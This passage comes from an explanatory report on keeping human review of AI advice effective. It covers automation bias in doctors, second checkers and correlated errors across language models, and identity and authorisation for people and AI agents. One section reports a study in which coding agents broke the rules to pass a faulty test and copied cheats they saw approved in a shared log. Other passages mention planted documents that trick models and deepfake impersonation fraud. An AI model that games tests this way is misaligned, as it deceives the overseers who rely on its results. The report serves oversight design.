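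When the citations looked good, doctors accepted most of the right advice but often failed to reject the wrong advice. A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that answers the question. A wrong answer that cites such a passage may be more dangerous than one with no source, because it looks verifiable.

There were few wrong answers, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, which may have made a vague passage look more convincing. A reviewer could read the passage with the answer hidden and note which answer it supports, though that takes longer. Being strict about sources can also lead reviewers to reject correct advice. When no citation seemed to support CORA, the doctors rejected its correct advice 33 times out of 50.

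Another option is to show how uncertain the advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

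This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned the cues at random and measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning. It has two important limits. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. And the researchers planted the errors themselves. Three other models may spot an error that somebody has inserted more easily than one that a model makes on its own, since they may be prone to the same mistake. (How far a second checker helps depends largely on that.)

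The abstract does not give the extra time the doctors took or how much correct advice they rejected. An amber light on a correct answer could easily slow doctors down and lead them to reject it. If the lights flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an adviser that is right in 90 of 100 cases will get 17 flags, 9 of them on correct answers.

### When explanations help

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem. Suppose an adviser factors 8,633 into 89 times 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer in a minute by multiplying them. Suppose instead that the adviser labels a shadow on a scan malignant because the edge is irregular. To check that, a radiologist has to read the scan, which is the job the adviser was supposed to make easier. A busy radiologist may just judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable,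 which it can even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Reviewers have less incentive to check advice when each check takes longer. If the adviser is wrong in one case in ten and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends at least 100 minutes for every error found. If each check takes one minute, the minimum falls to ten minutes. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verification was easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to corroborate.

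For a targeting team, this means "activity consistent with military use" is a poor explanation. "The image from 3 March shows twelve military trucks in the yard" is much better, because an analyst can open the image and count them. Even then, the analyst has checked only the trucks, and the reasons an adviser gives may not be what produced its answer.

Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations on 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other three groups received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

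Part of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. In cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. However, the step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness, so it is unclear whether the format itself also helped.

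The list of five did worse than expected. Doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but the radiologists matched the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% in the other formats. Perhaps a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering other diagnoses. However, the cases with wrong advice differed between formats, and the radiologists didn't record a first answer, so some of them may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

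Explanations that point to part of an image have a poor record. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to diagnoses, whether those were right or wrong.

In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information removed the gap between people's approval of AI recommendations and human ones. The researchers describe this as more thoughtful evaluation, but it could also mean that people approve more bad targets. An experiment would have to include targets known to be wrong to tell the two apart.

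The step-by-step answers take longer to read, averaging 189 words compared with 63 for the diagnoses alone. But radiologists followed correct diagnoses at least as often with the reasoning as without it.

### Does fluent argument hide errors?

Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. A model that can produce a persuasive case for a political opinion can presumably produce one for a wrong diagnosis. But a doctor can check a diagnosis, for example by ordering a blood test, whereas a political opinion often has no correct answer to look up.

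*Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong answer with the same evidence, once in confident prose and once as plain notes, and compare how often they caught the error.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with a full chain of wrong reasoning, and about 31% when it came with a short wrong explanation or paraphrase, so there is no sign that the longer argument was more misleading. *Trusting the Tool* cites work on office tasks in which people with fluent AI help felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. Such people seem unlikely to look for errors.

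Until someone runs the direct test, one precaution is to list the factual claims on which the recommendation depends, separately from the argument. The reviewer or the software can make the list, and the reviewer then checks the two or three claims that would change the decision if they were false. This takes a few minutes but may miss a fault in how the claims fit together.

### Planted test errors

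Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether the screeners notice. A team could test its reviewers the same way, by inserting known errors into the adviser's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Planting errors among the adviser's recommendations is a good way to measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes, given enough time. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 recommendations a day, four of which are planted errors. After 25 working days the reviewer has seen 100 planted errors, and if they caught 70, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. At three minutes each, the planted errors take 12 minutes a day. They have to resemble the adviser's real errors, because otherwise the reviewer learns to recognise the tests.

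Planted errors might also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If so, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as advisers improve, and planting errors could counteract this. But the trials with doctors used planted errors to measure reliance and did not test whether regular exposure to them improves vigilance.

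Planting errors may make reviewers too suspicious. If an adviser is wrong in 1% of cases and the team plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see three times as many errors as the adviser makes, and may reject more correct advice. Somebody must also make sure that no planted recommendation leads to action. For strikes or drug orders, running the exercise on a separate copy of the system is safer, although reviewers will then know that it is a test.

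### Training and accountability

The doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training on AI. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

There is better evidence that skill at the task itself helps. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions more often than the least experienced, and pathology staff with more years in the field gave less weight to the AI's estimates. Practice at reading scans without the adviser might therefore help a team resist wrong advice more than lessons about AI would. But this practice takes time away from other work, and more confident people may also reject more correct advice.

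Making people answer for their decisions could also help, since Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the things that seem to affect automation bias. The effect depends on what people have to answer for. If a hospital asks for a written reason only when a doctor overrides the adviser, agreeing becomes easier than overriding. If it punishes doctors only for following wrong advice, they will protect themselves by rejecting correct advice or ordering extra tests. Asking for reasons on a random sample of both agreements and overrides would be better. At two minutes each, 20 written reasons a day would take the team 40 minutes.

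## Does a second checker help?

When one reviewer misses too many of an adviser's errors, a team can add another reviewer or a second AI model. This helps more if the new checker misses different errors from the first. If both work from the same outdated file, for example, they will probably approve the same wrong target.

### The chance that both checkers miss

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the errors that reach them, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a given error is

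p² + r·p(1 − p)

The p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest is extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a version for checkers with different miss rates. If each checker misses 5% of errors, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
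|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 error in 400 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 138 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1 in 70 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 0% |

At r = 0.5, each checker still catches 95% of all errors, so testing them separately would suggest that the team is very safe. But each catches fewer than half of the errors that the other misses. (The two-sensor calculation for missile warning has the same structure, with false alarms in place of misses.)

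A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. With an independent checker who misses 20% of errors, one error in 100 would get past both checkers, compared with one in 38 before, even though the new checker misses four times as many errors as the one it replaces.

Independent checkers also stop more correct advice. If either checker can stop a recommendation, and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct advice, two independent checkers will stop almost 10% of it, compared with 5% for two checkers who always make the same mistakes.

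### Do groups use AI advice more sensibly?

The two experiments that compare groups with individuals suggest opposite answers. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. The experiment had 93 people decide alone and 92 groups of up to three discuss each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

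The groups followed COMPAS more often than the individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. This may be partly because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool. In a yes-or-no task, changing ten typical answers to match such a program would correct about six and make about four wrong.

In the chat logs, some groups used COMPAS's prediction as a starting point and some used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed, which may explain why they followed it. Using it as a tiebreaker is worrying because disagreement is a sign that a case is hard and needs more evidence, yet these groups settled it by giving the prediction extra weight. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on COMPAS less but were no more accurate.

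Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that wrong advice misled groups less than it misled individuals. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and six teams of four. A simulated chatbot gave 13 right answers and 6 wrong ones, starting with nine right answers to build trust. The students working alone finished with 69% of answers right, about the same as the chatbot, and the teams with 75% to 79%.

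The kind of task may explain the conflict. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but people in a chatroom can't show each other that a defendant will reoffend. If so, a group should help most when members can point to evidence the others can check, such as a date on an image. But six teams are too few to establish this, and neither experiment used professionals working in their own field.

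Natali and colleagues also varied whether teams discussed the puzzle before or after seeing the chatbot's answer. Teams that discussed it first were misled less often, but they also rejected more of its right answers and scored slightly lower overall (75% against 79%). The order may not be the cause, because these teams had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two minutes to discuss the puzzle with the advice in front of them.

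### When reviewers see each other's answers

If the second reviewer adopts the first one's verdict in half of all cases and judges the rest independently, r in the formula is 0.5. Two reviewers who each miss 5% of errors would then both miss one error in 38, instead of one in 400 if they judged every case independently. The records won't show this, because a signature looks the same whether the reviewer checked, trusted a colleague or deferred to a senior officer.

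Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded one prevents copying, but it doesn't make r zero, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose nine errors in ten are obvious, and the tenth involves a clinic that looks like a barracks from above, which each reviewer misses half the time. Each reviewer then misses 5% of all errors, and both miss 2.5%, even if they have never met. To catch the clinic error, the team needs a reviewer who looks at something other than the overhead image.

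People may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Even a modest drop in care can cancel the benefit of a second checker. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 80% of errors, but each member of a pair catches only 60%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 16% of errors, slightly fewer than the 20% that the lone reviewer misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, the pair misses 22%, and the team would do better with one person.

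A team can counter this by making each reviewer answer for a named task, such as confirming the date of the file or identifying the building. But if the reviewers divide the tasks completely, each task again has only one checker. For the few facts that would reverse the decision, it is probably worth paying both of them to check. (Some organisations require two people to authorise a critical action, but that controls who can act and doesn't guarantee two independent judgements.)

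### An assigned dissenter

A team can also appoint someone, often called a devil's advocate, to argue against the recommendation. This gives one person a reason to look for evidence that the others have stopped looking for. It also makes objecting less awkward for a junior member in this role, since the team expects it.

However, a dissenter assigned to argue against every recommendation will oppose right and wrong ones alike, so the team learns nothing from the objection itself and has to judge whether the argument contains a fact it can check. Colleagues may also discount someone they know is playing a part. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) lists older studies that compare assigned dissent with genuine dissent. A member who really disagrees is likely to have noticed something, so the team should hear that person first.

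A language model can play the dissenter too. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a model to identify a group's current favourite applicant, pick a rival and make a strong case for the rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. For a targeting team, the equivalent would be the best case that the building is civilian. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a member who disagrees with the majority can privately send an objection to the model, which works it into its own argument so that the others don't know whose objection it was.

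In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a participant in a junior role said the AI dissenter made them feel less alone in disagreeing. However, participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. These remarks support using an AI dissenter to help quiet members speak, but they don't show that it helps a team catch an adviser's errors. To show that, a study would have to count the wrong recommendations the dissenter stopped and the right ones it led the team to reject.

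An AI dissenter that reads the same files as the adviser can miss the same errors. If the file lists a building as a barracks, the dissenter may argue about whether it is worth striking without ever questioning whether it is a barracks.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model is a cheap checker, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes, even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

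Out of 100 questions that both models get wrong, about 60 would produce matching answers, so a team comparing answers could detect only the other 40 or so. This 60% is not the r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models get wrong.

Errors were more similar among models from the same company. They were also more similar among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A team that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get similar mistakes from both.

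Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This is fairly direct evidence about using one AI to check another, but the marker only compared answers. A checker that can open the sources and look for contradictions might do better.

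*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a value for r. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 5% of errors would both miss about one error in 48. The correlation may be different for such checkers, because the models in the study were wrong about a third of the time, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

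Adding more models helped very little. The panel of nine got 72.0% of the items right, and the best single model got 71.8%. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is equivalent to with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between judges. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

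Kohli estimates that panels of people provide four to six independent votes on the same items. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' errors, although the estimate assumes the annotators are interchangeable and uses ten of them instead of nine.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a large group of models fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, but no voting scheme could have solved them, because no model had the right answer.

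Choosing a checker from another model family reduces the correlation, but may not reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models that judged whether claims were true. Some tests read these judgments from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one such method, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%), and with another method the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The models' own error rates also mattered and varied a lot. A team should therefore compare candidate checkers by how many errors both the checker and the adviser miss, because a low correlation or a different brand doesn't guarantee few shared errors.

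### What happens when an AI checks AI advice

In the studies of correlated errors, the models mostly answered on their own, but a checker usually sees the adviser's answer and supporting claims, which can change what it looks for. *Trusting the Tool* tested this by having language models examine code for security flaws while reading notes from an analysis program. The researchers made some of the notes false, with either an assurance that a safety check was present or a warning that one was missing.

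False assurances did more damage than false alarms. They lowered the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models seem to look for the missing check when they receive an alarm, but an assurance gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

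Deepseek-chat could have caught most of the false assurances, since it refuted 76% of them, and 79% of the false alarms, when asked to check each claim separately. The researchers then split the task into two requests, one to verify the notes and another to judge the code with the refuted notes marked. On new code with false assurances, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify had looked even better at first, but most of the gain disappeared on new examples. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes did little against false assurances.

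For a team with an AI adviser, this suggests giving the checking model statements such as "no civilians present" or "no bleed visible" one at a time, along with the original evidence. The study doesn't show how well this would work outside code, where the evidence is often incomplete. The false notes also contradicted code the model was given, but a checker can't refute a false statement about a building if it has only the same outdated file as the adviser.

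An AI checker can work very well even when it is the same model as the agents it checks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave automated agents programming problems with one faulty test, so that only code that broke the rules could pass every test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer using the same model as the agents read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The reviewer probably did so well because the violation was visible in the code and the rule against it was explicit.

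But rejecting the cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. Agents could see the cheats in a shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 who saw one went on to cheat (34%). In a separate experiment, only 7% of agents working alone had cheated. After seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% did. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

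Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials, so the problem depends heavily on the model. The experiments were about deliberate rule-breaking in code and didn't measure how often an AI reviewer would catch an honest mistake in a diagnosis or a target file. They do show that agents that start out independent can stop being so when they read each other's work. If several AI checkers share a log of verdicts, one wrong approval could plausibly spread to the rest. Hiding the log until every checker has finished would prevent this. Removing rejected work from the record might also help, though Vaid leaves that to future research.

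Several AI opinions can also make people too confident. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people's confidence rose after AI advice in most conditions, and the number of AI advisers had no consistent effect on how much people relied on them. Agreement among AI advisers justifies extra confidence only if their errors are reasonably independent.

### Making checks more independent

The most reliable step is to give the checker different data. If the adviser identified a building from satellite images and a database, the checker could start from recent ground reports, a phone directory or public maps, though a map copied from the database would add nothing. At Minab, a checker could have used the school's own website.

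A second checker that uses a different method helps when no other data exists. A small program that adds up fuel and distances is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes in a transport plan, and a person who phones the hospital may catch an error that two image readers both miss. Even a narrow checker can be useful. In the 5% example, an independent checker that catches only half of all errors is about as good as one that catches 95% but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first.

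The team can also ask the second checker, as it might ask a single reviewer, to judge the evidence before seeing the adviser's recommendation. The checker receives only the evidence and says what a building is, rather than approving or rejecting "strike this barracks". The team can do the same with an AI checker, provided the evidence doesn't include the adviser's summary.

### Measuring the overlap

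To find out whether any of this has worked, a team needs cases with known errors, such as past mistakes or errors it has planted. Both checkers review all the cases without seeing each other's verdicts, and the team counts the errors each checker missed and the errors both missed.

If two checkers each miss 40 of 400 known errors, and their misses are independent, about four errors would get past both. If 12 get past both, the correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.22. In that case, the second checker catches 90% of all the errors, but only 28 of the 40 that the first one missed, or 70%. The 70% is the useful figure when deciding whether to pay for the second checker.

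The test needs many known errors because joint misses are rare. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and r is 0.5, a team that tests them on only 100 errors has about a one in 14 chance of seeing no joint misses, and might then wrongly conclude that the checkers are independent. With 400 errors, the team would expect about ten joint misses, compared with one if the checkers were independent.

Routine work doesn't show how often both checkers give the same wrong answer, because nobody has a reason to investigate unless the checkers disagree. The team therefore has to take a random sample of the cases on which they agreed and establish the truth from an outside source.

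Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that catches some of the errors two AI checkers share, and the team doesn't need to know the truth to use it. The team puts two opposite claims to each model separately, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. The share of claim pairs where this happens is a minimum for how often both models accept the same false claim. The true rate can be much higher, because the test misses errors that both models make consistently, such as calling a clinic a barracks and denying that it is a clinic.

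## How are human operators and automated agents verified?

Even two independent checkers are no protection if an impostor sends the approval or an agent acts through somebody else's login. A team needs to know who each participant in a decision is, whether they have the authority for this step, whether they are fit to take it, and whether they really sent the instruction that bears their name. These are separate checks, because an officer with a genuine badge may be drunk, or may know nothing about an order that someone else sent in their name.

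| Question | Check on a person | Check on an agent | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Badge, PIN or call-back | Its own identifier and secret key | Whether they may do this |
| May they do this? | Role and list of powers | Signed delegation with limits | Whether they should |
| Are they fit to do it? | Review of health, conduct and training | Tests of this version on this task | Whether they are right this time |
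| Did they send this? | Authentication code or call-back | Signature on the exact request | Whether someone tricked or forced them |

### Two-person control and personnel reliability

Two-person control requires two authorised people for a critical step, each of whom knows the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly. In an American Minuteman missile launch centre, for example, one officer can't reach all the switches that a launch requires. Two-person control is strong protection against a rogue individual. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without an order and pairs form at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two such officers. It is weak protection against a mistake that both people share, such as believing a forged order.

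The US military checks whether people are fit for nuclear duties through its Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out its mandatory procedures. The program covers people who work with command-and-control systems as well as those who handle the weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*.

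According to the careers site ClearanceJobs, the selection process requires a certifying official to review the nominee's background investigation, personnel file and health records, check their qualifications and interview them. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and some people in command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations. The official and others then continue to monitor the person's behaviour and performance. This monitoring is probably the most useful part, because it can reveal problems that begin after the initial review, such as drinking.

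None of these checks proves that someone is reliable. Spies are so rare that most of the people a polygraph flags will probably be honest, which is the same base-rate problem that cancer screening has. Skill can be hard to verify too. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating, even though they had to meet the program's standards.

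### Codes, challenges and call-backs

An authentication code helps show that an order is genuine. The sender and the recipient hold matching secret codes, and the recipient rejects any order whose code doesn't match. Each code is safe to use only once, because anyone who overhears it can repeat it.

With challenge and response, the recipient asks a question that changes every time. For example, both sides might hold the same secret table, and the recipient asks for the entry in row K, column 4. If each entry has two letters, an impostor without the table has a 1 in 676 chance of guessing it.

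An impostor can also get the answer from the real commander, by phoning under some pretext and asking for the same entry. The recipient then hears a correct response attached to an order that the commander never gave. The digital remedy is to calculate the response from the challenge, the full text of the order and a secret key, so that a response to one order doesn't fit another. (Digital signatures protect data feeds in much the same way.)

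In a call-back, which needs no code, the recipient ends the call and contacts the supposed sender on a number from the organisation's own directory. Requiring the sender to confirm the order this way stops an impostor who can only place calls, but not one who has taken over the sender's phone or altered the directory. A genuine sender may also fail to answer in time.

A valid code shows that an order is authentic, but not that it is wise. If President Carter had ordered retaliation because of NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, the code on the order would have been valid. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. The Personnel Reliability Program covers the launch crew but not the president. A code also doesn't show whether someone is threatening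 the sender, so some organisations issue a second code that looks normal but signals duress.

### Familiar faces and voices

Most organisations don't use secret tables, and their staff have long relied on recognising a colleague's face or voice. This check failed in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of the engineering and design firm Arup. An employee received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. In a video meeting, the supposed officer then asked for 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, according to the design magazine Dezeen. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but sent about US$25.6 million.

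Police said everyone else in the meeting was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology, AI that imitates a person's face or voice.

The employee discovered the fraud by checking with headquarters. Doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss. Checking after the first transfer would still have saved most of the money, since the transfers averaged about US$1.7 million each.

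The familiar colleagues on the screen may have seemed like independent confirmations, but the same fraudsters had produced them all. A second approver who joined the same meeting might not have helped either. That person would have had to contact the financial officer separately.

Impostors have since used the method against governments as well as companies. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in AI-generated voice and text messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which criminals used a synthetic version of Singapore's prime minister to help take US$3.8 million from one victim.

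CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026) reports a larger case, in which a cloned voice helped move about €95 million out of an Italian bank. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so its account needs confirmation from the bank or the police.

It is hard to say how common such fraud is. In *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, Stone (2026) cites FBI figures of 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. The figures don't count impersonation separately, and they leave out victims who never realised AI was involved.

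Trying to spot a faked voice or video is a poor defence against impersonation. According to CaraComp, cloning tools need only about three seconds of someone's voice, and a listener can't reliably tell the copy from the original. Stone gives similar advice about video. Both recommend checking the request through a channel the caller doesn't control, such as a saved phone number. CaraComp also suggests a written call-back rule for workplaces.

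A written rule also means a junior employee doesn't have to accuse a senior one of being fake. If everyone phones back before any large transfer or change to a strike order, the call is routine. The rule has to cover urgent requests too, because an impostor will usually claim to be in a hurry.

### Giving an agent its own identity

Many agents already pass for people because they log in with their users' passwords. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent security by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. If an officer's agent logs in as the officer and deletes a file, the deletion will be logged under the officer's name. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

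*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar program read someone's flight bookings without learning their airline password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is. Both rely on tokens, small digital passes that a service checks before it answers a request.

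In this design, one token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can specify where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn the permission. A service that receives all three tokens can verify that it is dealing with an agent, whose agent it is, and what the user has allowed.

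The agent's token can also list what the agent can and can't do, which gives other systems some evidence of whether the agent is fit for a task. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the patient's full record, including a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat that it didn't use all the information. With information about this limit, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

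A token can list only the agent's known limits. If the agent mistakes one clinic in five for a barracks, that error won't be listed unless someone has tested the agent on clinics. The token may also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model behind the agent.

Permissions work best when ordinary software can enforce them. Software can enforce a rule that the agent may read one table and change nothing, even if a planted document tricks the model, whereas an instruction such as "don't open anything sensitive" depends on how the model interprets "sensitive". South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into enforceable rules, which the user then corrects and approves. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work. A user in a hurry could also approve a rule that is much too broad.

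### From a duty officer to a database and back

A duty officer in a targeting cell wants to know, at 2 a.m., when anyone last confirmed what a certain building is for. With the design of South and colleagues and some of the measures in NIST's post, the request could go like this:

1. The officer logs in with a card and a PIN, and the identity service issues a token for the officer. This is good evidence of identity unless someone has obtained both the card and the PIN.
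2. The officer chooses an agent from the unit's register. Its token gives the model version and states that it reads text but not images.
3. The officer signs a delegation that lets this agent read building records for one district until 2:30 and change nothing.
4. The agent sends its query with the tokens and proves that it holds its own secret key. The database checks the signatures, the time, the district and whether anyone has cancelled the delegation. If the agent asks about a neighbouring district, the database refuses.
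5. The database signs the record and returns it. It also logs the officer, the agent, the query and the time.
6. The agent reports that the building is a barracks and that someone last confirmed this in 2017. The officer can open the signed record and compare it with the agent's summary.

The officer now has good evidence that the record came from the right database and that the agent had permission to read it. None of this shows that the building is still a barracks, but the date gives the officer a reason to ask for a new image.

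If the answer leads to a strike request, the commander's approval has to be just as specific. Google's protocol for payments by agents is a possible model. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), it uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction. For a strike, the hash could cover the target, the munition and the estimate of civilian harm. If a planner switched to a munition with a larger blast, the hash would change and the commander's approval would no longer match it.

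*Provable Authority* proposes two further safeguards. One is a credential that works only once, so an approval can't be reused for a second action. The other is to reserve part of a limit before issuing that credential. Suppose a hospital lets its agents order ten units of blood a day, and they have already ordered six. Two agents that check the total at the same moment would each find four units left and could each order four, bringing the total to 14. If the system reserves the first agent's four units before approving the order, it will refuse the second agent's.

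### What organisations have deployed

Standards for agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a demonstration project. Many of its questions are basic, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent. Another is how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

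The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them but is still collecting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the page's term for AI.)

The first stage of the project covers agents inside a single organisation and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. An allied headquarters or a hospital that receives requests from another organisation's agents will therefore need other guidance. The concept paper also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them, which would leave out some AI advisers.

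Some of the components are further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how government agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. Jadhav (2026) also reports, in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, that Nvidia has introduced a platform that combines controls on agents as they run with optional hardware monitoring. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants.

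The existence of these products and protocols doesn't show how many military units or hospitals give their agents separate identities. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, says organisations have implemented less detailed control than people and agents expect from identity systems. NIST's remarks about shared passwords also suggest this gap.

### Agents that call other agents

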